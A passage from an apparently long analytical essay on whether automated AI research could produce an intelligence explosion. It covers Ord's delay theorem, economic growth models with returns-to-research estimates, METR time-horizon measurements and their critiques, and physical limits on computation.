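where the speed of growth depends on what A was a time T earlier. He states that a fixed delay rules out a singularity, and this is easy to prove one delay at a time. Take f(A) = A² and T = 1 year, with A equal to 1 until time zero. During the first year, the speed depends only on values of A from before time zero, so it stays at 1 and A rises from 1 to 2. During the second year, the speed depends on the values from the first year. These were at most 2, so the speed is at most 4, and A reaches 4.3. After the third year it is 13.3.

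The same step works for any continuous f. The speed in each period depends only on earlier values of A, which are finite, so A is still finite when the period ends. Repeating the step shows that A is finite at every date. Without the delay, A would have become infinite after one year. With a delay, A can become infinite in finite time only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

Applying the argument to Ord's version of Solomonoff's calculation gives a date at which the approach to infinity ends. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 3.9 years in all. The sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, as do all later ones. Growth is then exponential, at 12 doublings a year. The table shows the effect of other minimum times.

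| Minimum time per doubling | Doublings before it takes effect | Date when it takes effect | Speed in year 5, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | infinite since year 4 |
| one day | 10 | year 3.996 | 10¹¹³ |
| one week | 7 | year 3.97 | 10¹⁸ |
| one month | 5 | year 3.88 | 262,144 |
| one year | 2 | year 3 | 16 |

If the minimum is a month or less, the curve follows the singular one until the last few weeks before year 4, so nobody could detect the limit from early observations. After that, the minimum makes an enormous difference. But even a minimum of one day, which rules out an infinity, allows speeds so high that physical limits on computers would have to stop the growth much earlier.

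A minimum round length can also take effect gradually. Suppose that 2.4 months of the original two-year round are spent waiting for something that faster thinking can't shorten, such as a factory process. The rounds then take 24, 13.2, 7.8 and 5.1 months, and approach 2.4 months. The first ten take 5.6 years instead of just under 4, and growth settles at five doublings a year.

A minimum of one month is very optimistic for the hardware loop that Solomonoff described. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centres now take about two years to build. Machine researchers might shorten that, but setting concrete and delivering materials would still take time.

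### Loops from seconds to decades

AI research contains many feedback loops, and some take much less time than building a data centre. In Ord's examples, replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving how companies train a model takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) in seconds.

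Ord's theorem describes one round after another, whereas these loops overlap, but the argument about delays still applies. Let τ be the shortest time in which any improvement can lead to another. Every improvement that arrives within the next τ must come from work already under way. A finite system can have begun only a finite amount of work, so as long as each piece brings a finite gain, the system is still finite after τ. This holds however many loops run at once and whenever they start.

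But τ is the length of the shortest loop, which in AI research may be only seconds. A minimum that short would rule out growth to infinity in finite time but would hardly limit growth in practice. If an AI system could improve itself by 1% every second without running out of improvements, its ability would double every 70 seconds.

Ord therefore relies on a different limit. He expects short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. For example, if a model keeps redesigning its scaffold but stays the same itself, it will find some gains and then few more.

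For example, suppose companies train a new model every three months, each twice as capable as the last, while better scaffolds can add at most 50% to any model's capability. The system gains its 50% within minutes of each release, then stops improving until the next model. Its capability grows 16-fold a year because the models double in capability every three months. The faster loop of scaffold improvements makes the system 1.5 times as capable at any date but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate.

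Short loops can contribute more if they speed up the longer ones. Better tools might help researchers find a better training method in a week instead of a month. But the training run still takes time, and once the tools stop improving, the help they give stops growing. Short loops could sustain growth alone only if their gains added up without limit on the same model and chips.

This part of Ord's case is a judgement about AI rather than a theorem. It seems sound for scaffolds but less certain for loops of intermediate length. Ord's list of loops also includes an AI system that adjusts its own weights, the numbers set during training. If such adjustments could replace most full training runs, the important loop might take days or hours instead of months. How far software could improve without new chips also depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to estimate.

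### Ord's four phases

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each generation takes some minimum time and ability has a ceiling. He assumes that each generation multiplies ability by a constant factor.

- **Phase 0.** People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at their pace.
- **Phase 1.** AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
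- **Phase 2.** The rounds can't get much shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Phase 3.** Ability approaches its ceiling and levels off, as in logistic growth.

In the example with a minimum of one month, phase 1 lasts 3.9 years. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, the machines would need about 15 more doublings to reach it, so phase 2 could last little more than a year.

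The ceiling may be far below the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be far worse than the best program for the same chip. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Explosions that start from different kinds of AI could therefore stop at different levels.

These phases depend on Ord's assumptions. If ability reaches its ceiling before the rounds reach their minimum length, phase 2 never happens. If each round adds a fixed amount to ability instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor, growth in phase 2 is linear. If the factor rises with ability, growth in phase 2 is still super-exponential, but ability doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

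The change could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI simply made research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A graph of ability in phase 1 looks much the same whether or not the generation time is near its minimum, but the length of each round, and the reasons it can't be shorter, would show how much acceleration is left.

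## Automated AI research in economic growth models

If AI systems did all AI research, each improvement would enlarge the research workforce, because the same chips could run more AI researchers. Each improvement would also use up an idea and leave harder ones to find. Economists weigh these two effects with equations they first wrote for human inventors. The equations treat feedback as instant, so their solutions can reach infinity in finite time. Ord's theorem rules this out if every round of feedback takes some minimum time.

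### Jones's equation with AI as the researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ measures their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so if β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

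For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Each time the number of researchers doubles, cumulative research effort then also doubles, and technology doubles λ/β times. This ratio is the returns parameter r. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, across the American economy, each 1% improvement raises the effort needed for the next by about 3.1%, which corresponds to an r of about a third.

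Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Let A be the efficiency of their software, measured by how many researchers of a given ability each chip can run. The workforce is then L = CA, and Ord shows that Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that r is above one, the growth rate rises with a power of A and the blow-up condition holds. If r is one, growth is exponential, and if r is below one, it is slower than exponential. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one in exactly the same cases.)

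The table compares three values of r, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 19% longer | the same | 11% shorter |
| Time to improve 1,000-fold | 12 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Time to improve a million-fold | 82 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Time to reach infinity | never | never | 4.6 years |

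When r is 0.8, progress never stops. Efficiency eventually grows as the fourth power of time.

r determines whether there is a singularity, but not when it occurs. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling is only 6% shorter than the one before, and the singularity comes after 8.9 years instead of 4.6.

### Feedback through the whole economy

Computing power need not stay fixed, because a richer economy can build more chips. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when this wider loop leads to an infinity. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, restates their model, which in slightly different notation is

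Y = A^σ K^u N^(1−u)

dA/dt = S^λ K^v A^(1−β)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and computers, and N and S are fixed numbers of workers and researchers. Capital does a share u of the tasks in producing goods and a share v of the tasks in research, and σ measures how strongly technology raises output. The economy invests a fixed share of its output in new capital. Output, capital and technology all become infinite in finite time if

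σ/(1 − u) × v/β > 1

The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises if technology improves by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually rises if capital increases by 1%. If their product is above one, each round of feedback amplifies the change. Wear and tear on capital doesn't alter this condition, because it grows only in proportion to capital and the feedback eventually outgrows it. The economist Phil Trammell corrected an error in the original proof. Jones's note gives a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found in December 2025.

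For example, suppose that σ is 1 and β is 3, close to the estimate for the American economy. If capital does a third of the tasks in both production and research, the product is only 1/6. It reaches one when capital does three-quarters of the tasks in both. Automation can therefore lead to an infinity in this model even if people still do a quarter of the tasks.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that this loop could restore the feedback that growth lost when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. He concluded that growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. But all the experts in a survey he cites thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100.

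Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) extended the analysis to sectors that improve one another. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), their model uses a matrix whose entries measure how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in each of the others. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one.

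Suppose that in a two-sector model, software improves at a speed proportional to software^0.5 × hardware^0.6, and hardware improves at a speed proportional to hardware^0.5 × software^0.6. If only software doubles, it improves 1.4 times as fast, so its growth rate falls. If both double, each improves 2.14 times as fast, and both growth rates increase by 7%. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Growth rates can therefore keep rising only if both sectors improve. The hardware part of the loop is slower, however, because it requires building factories.

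### Tasks that resist automation

The formula of Aghion, Jones and Jones assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work, but often it can't. If people must approve every experiment, even a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers can run only as many as people can approve. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the others account for more and more of the cost and eventually limit overall growth.

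The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, which is zero if research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose that people must do a share h of research tasks and AI can do unlimited amounts of the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that total research is then at most

h^(−1/(1−ε))

times what the same people could do without AI. If they must do 10% of the tasks, the limit is 10 times when ε is zero and about 370 times when ε is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. As ε approaches one, the value implicit in the formula of Aghion, Jones and Jones, the limit disappears.

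If ε is below one, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if the human share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli derives two conditions for this, with the numbers of people and chips held fixed. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency, meaning how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, must more than double. The limit set by the remaining human tasks must also more than double, which depends on capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can perform.

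The model reaches infinity in finite time if both the efficiency and capability conditions hold, even though people always have some tasks left. Efficiency alone is not enough because people then limit the pace of research, and capability alone is not enough because the same chips have to cover more tasks while the AI workforce doesn't grow.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. On a steady path, this ratio equals λ/β. In Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff grows 2.4-fold. These are continuously compounded rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

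Tadepalli also collected estimates from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
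| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include values both above and below one, as do Tadepalli's own. His efficiency returns have a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and his estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

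The efficiency range includes one because software efficiency and research effort have grown at similar rates, so a modest error in either can move the ratio from one side of one to the other. With efficiency growth held at 0.92, varying only staff growth across Tadepalli's range changes r from 0.8 to 1.4.

Efficiency growth is even less certain. The falling price of running open models suggests that the computing power needed for a fixed test score falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, which would make r about 1.4. Another study retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Counting only that 2.6-fold gain would make r about 0.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of runs with the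 fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The capability returns depend on other guesses about how research work divides into short and long tasks, and how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli needed these guesses to turn METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete into an estimate of how fast the human share shrinks. If long tasks make up as much of the work as his range allows, and no task can replace another, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 0.5.

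All the historical estimates also cover a period when computing power grew rapidly, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that, if so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. They also give reasons why r might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

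Chan and colleagues averaged the results of Ho and Whitfill and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, and the equation reaches infinity less than two months later. But a λ above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. The estimated effect of researchers may include the effects of faster computers.

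### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as for reasoning. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments and reasoning have to grow together, a larger AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for chips to run experiments.

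Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using changes in their relative prices. The answer depends on how much computing power a useful experiment needs. Suppose first that it needs 1% as much as the largest training run. A company with a fixed number of chips can then run only 100 experiments with the computing power of one such training run. More efficient software makes each experiment more informative but doesn't increase that number. Chan and colleagues report that, in this case, the limited data suggest software improvements alone can't produce an explosion.

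If a test on a small model of fixed ability is enough, each gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed for the test, so the number of experiments can rise with the number of AI researchers. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but many innovations help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of Whitfill and Wu inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49% applies to a world without this bottleneck.

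Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet data to sustain even the current pace. AI systems can generate their own data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly, but biology may still depend on slow laboratory work.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's September 2026 figures, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it.

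Such a share does not measure how much AI speeds up research. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. An analysis by METR (2026) of an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic likewise separates coding from other work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, the researcher finishes projects only 1.8 times as fast.

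Overall progress also speeds up less than the staff do, because experiments still take chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the pace of progress would double if research labour were about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied that labour would have to be about 40 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues used such reports for a rough test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. On the capabilities index they use, making software 2.7 times as efficient is worth about 6.5 points. They assume an r of about one, so progress can keep accelerating only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain after models had improved by 16 points, which is only 9% per point, and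 the fourfold figure is probably too high. The feedback was therefore still too weak on average over that period, but the gain per point appeared to be rising.

METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic more directly from August to October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR saw no clear bottleneck so far. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR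 had found most informative.

These results changed some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

However, a doubling of the pace is very weak evidence about r. In Jones's equation, the growth rate is δL^λ/A^β. If AI doubles L^λ, the growth rate doubles at once, whatever β is. The pace can also keep rising for a while with r below one, as AI takes over more tasks from people. After that, the workforce can grow only through better software, and r determines what happens.

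Even then, the difference would take time to appear. With the values in the first table, and research fully automated, an r of 0.8 halves the pace of progress only after software has become 16 times as efficient, which takes about two and a half years. An r of 1.2 doubles the pace after a 64-fold improvement, which takes a little over two years. To estimate r sooner, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how much progress an extra unit of each produces, but companies have published almost none of this.

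### Growth before a cut-off

According to Ord, modellers use the hyperbola for the part of the path where it fits and expect something to end the hyperbolic growth later. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below one, because progress will reach computational and physical limits. They add that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year. They also note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

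Some parts of AI software are already close to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and can therefore improve only twofold. Parts that AI can't improve also limit how efficient the whole system can become. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total only halves. AI progress could therefore come in spurts, each ending when the remaining parts use most of the computing power.

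How much growth happens before a cut-off depends on what the cut-off is. Suppose first that no doubling can take less than a month. With an r of 1.2, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of six months, software becomes about 47,000 times as efficient in the 3.8 years before the doubling time falls to a month. With the same six-month start but the steeper acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, the doubling time falls to a month after only 21 months, and software becomes only about 100 times as efficient. Less growth happens in this case because the doubling time reaches its minimum sooner. Efficiency can then keep growing exponentially, doubling every month.

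Suppose software efficiency could improve at most 1,000-fold. Based on the first table, it would reach that ceiling in 3.1 years with an r of 1.2 and in 12 years with an r of 0.8, ignoring any slowdown near the ceiling. For comparison, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

Progress could accelerate dramatically even if r is below one. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Suppose the workforce grows 1,000-fold, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.8. The pace of progress rises 32-fold at first and is still ten times the original after software has become 10,000 times as efficient. This calculation ignores experiments, and the millions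 of AI researchers would have to compete for the same chips to run them.

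## AI task length as a measure that can reach infinity

To know whether AI progress is accelerating, researchers need a measure of what AI can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Tadepalli based his capability returns on it. A time horizon could become infinite without anything impossible happening, so a forecast isn't wrong just because it predicts an infinite time horizon.

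### How METR measures the horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

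p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 23% of ten-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute.

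METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks would ruin them. If the best possible score were 98%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero (METR, 2026).

### Measured values and their limits

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five-hour estimate is right, the lower end would mean almost no progress between the two models, and the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

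The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person more than eight hours. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest are estimated. In May, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. AI models did less well on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were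 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether the trend is exponential

On the enlarged collection, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but recent doublings have been faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

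The growth rate has therefore risen, so the growth is super-exponential by the logarithmic-chart test. But a single change from one exponential to a faster one would look much the same. Companies may have caused such a change when they began to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The share of spending that goes to reinforcement learning can't keep rising forever.

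METR fits an exponential to AI task length, and found that it matched the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. That test came before most of the recent acceleration, so it is weak evidence about the trend since then.

Errors in the human times probably don't explain the acceleration. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Making every horizon too long by the same factor wouldn't change the trend's shape, but an error that grows with task length could. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short.

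The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, growth in their time horizon would seem to speed up in this easier range and then slow down again. This could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, but not the faster growth in 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

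### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI research becoming largely automated within a few years. In its supporting timelines forecast, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others gave roughly equal weight to the horizon growing exponentially and to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 50 months, and the horizon is then infinite. If each takes 20% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 months. A few years of noisy data can hardly distinguish 10% from 20%.

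A critic who writes as titotal objected that the starting horizon hardly affects when the curve ends. Suppose again that the first doubling takes five months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes then reaches a month of working time after 31 months. One that starts at one second, 900 times shorter, takes 43 months, only a year longer. With exponential growth, the shorter start would add four years. Titotal also argued that the forecast contained too little evidence for this curve, and that a widely shared graph showed a different curve from the one in the model.

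Lifland accepted the criticism of the graph, corrected some errors in the model, and defended the idea of accelerating growth. An AI that could do all the tasks people can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The doublings might also get easier, because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one.

The first argument shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if the horizon is ever to become infinite. It doesn't show that the acceleration has begun, or that it is 10% per doubling. The second argument is plausible but hard to test with so few long tasks in the collection. Fithian's result suggests the opposite for tasks of up to a few hours.

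In the AI Futures Project's later model, released in December 2025, the horizon depends on effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) and no longer directly on the calendar date. Each doubling of the horizon can require a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last, so the horizon can still become infinite, but the date when it does depends on how quickly companies add chips and improve software. The model also assumes that AI can automate coding once the horizon reaches a long but finite length, so its forecasts don't require an infinite horizon.

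The line on the graph soon proved too steep. It reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon in November 2025 was a little under an hour. A curve with milder acceleration would still reach infinity, but later.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with the horizons OpenAI and Google found for their own work. Naam reports that at 80% success, the *AI 2027* curve gives horizons more than 110 times as long as the companies found, and estimates that extend METR's trend give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. A large gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them. A constant gap would also leave the growth rate unchanged. But Naam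 also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either forecast between June and October. This slower growth is stronger evidence against the forecasts than the gap is, though it covers only four months at one company.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures. If an AI agent makes fatal errors at random, at a constant rate h per hour of work (measured by how long the work would take a person), it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−ht). The mean time between failures is then 1/h, and the 50% horizon is 0.69/h.

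Now suppose that developers reduce the error rate from 0.1 per hour to zero over five years, by the same amount each year.

| Year | Errors per hour | Mean time between failures | 50% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 hours | 6.9 hours | 45% |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 20 hours | 14 hours | 67% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 50 hours | 35 hours | 85% |
| 4.9 | 0.002 | 500 hours | 347 hours | 98.4% |
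| 4.99 | 0.0002 | 5,000 hours | 3,466 hours | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures, M, grows at 0.02M² per year, so it follows the same hyperbolic law as the 1960 population formula. M becomes infinite in year 5, but the agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises by less than 0.2 percentage points in the last hundredth of a year before that.

If the error rate instead falls by the same percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially and is finite at every date. In this simple model, the horizon doubles every four months if the error rate halves every four months, so an exponential trend is not evidence that errors are about to disappear. If the error rate can't fall below some minimum, the horizon levels off. With a minimum of one fatal error per 10,000 hours, it would level off at about 6,900 hours, or three and a half years of full-time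 work.

An agent's errors matter only if it doesn't catch them. People make mistakes every day and still complete projects that take years, because they notice and correct most of those mistakes. An agent that did the same could have a very long horizon without becoming much less prone to error.

Real failures are not spread evenly over tasks, though. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfect. If it solved 70% of the tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, but its 80% horizon would be zero. Only a model that never failed would have an infinite horizon at every level of reliability.

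Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Most real tasks that take months involve working with other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Different choices of long tasks could therefore give quite different trends.

Ord proved that when each round of improvement adds a finite amount, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds become arbitrarily short. An infinite horizon would not contradict this theorem, because the horizon could go from finite to infinite in a single round. This would happen if one new model removed the last remaining source of errors, even though the error rate would fall by only a finite amount.

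### Singularities that depend on the measure

Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of them has a singularity, so does the other, but one can grow super-exponentially while the other does not.

If a measure A reaches infinity in finite time, its logarithm, B, does so at the same moment, so taking logarithms can't remove a singularity. But it can hide super-exponential growth. If A grows double-exponentially, B grows only exponentially, and someone who recorded only B would see no super-exponential growth. Logarithms also make a singularity harder to see coming. If A is 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1, then with a billionth of the time left, A is a billion, B is about 21, and the logarithm of B is about 3.

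In the table, the mean time between failures becomes infinite when reliability reaches its maximum of 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, like the one at a black hole's event horizon, and contrasts it with an essential singularity, which does not come from the choice of measure. The infinity is harmless because an agent could, at least in principle, make no errors on a certain kind of task.

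Ord notes that an AI system with an infinite horizon could still be poor at learning from few examples, or at creative work, if the tasks didn't test for these. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Measures of efficiency have a similar limitation. Unlimited computing power might not help current systems much in fields where no program can check the answers, and METR's results on judgment suggest that such gaps exist.

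An infinite horizon would also do little to produce the runaway feedback in models of automated research. The horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, not how fast the agent works. An agent that never failed could still need months to train its successor, so the time between generations would not shrink to zero.

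## Physical limits on speed, energy and information

An AI agent could have an infinite time horizon just by making no errors, but infinite computing power would be much harder to get. A computer could perform infinitely many operations a second only if some operations took no time or infinitely many parts worked at once, and known physics allows neither in a machine of finite size and energy. But the limits are so high that the world's computing power could double dozens of times before reaching them.

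### Energy limits speed

To perform a logical operation, a computer has to change from one state to a clearly different one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

Δt = πħ/2E

to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, concluded that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

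The total energy of a kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise this limit, because each part runs slower in proportion. If a million parts each have a millionth of the energy, each runs a million times slower.

Computing power could therefore become infinite at a finite date only if the energy available to computers also became infinite. A fixed volume can't hold unlimited energy, because too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. A one-litre sphere can hold at most about seven times the mass of the Earth.

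Real computers are far slower than Lloyd's limit because almost all their energy is locked up in their mass. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter, storing one bit in each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limits stricter. For Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, it puts the maximum speed a thousand times lower if the parts work in parallel, and a billion times lower if the steps come one after another.

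Lloyd's limit assumes that every operation puts some part of the computer into a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. If some other kind of operation didn't need to do this, the computer would still run into limits on memory.

### Memory and heat

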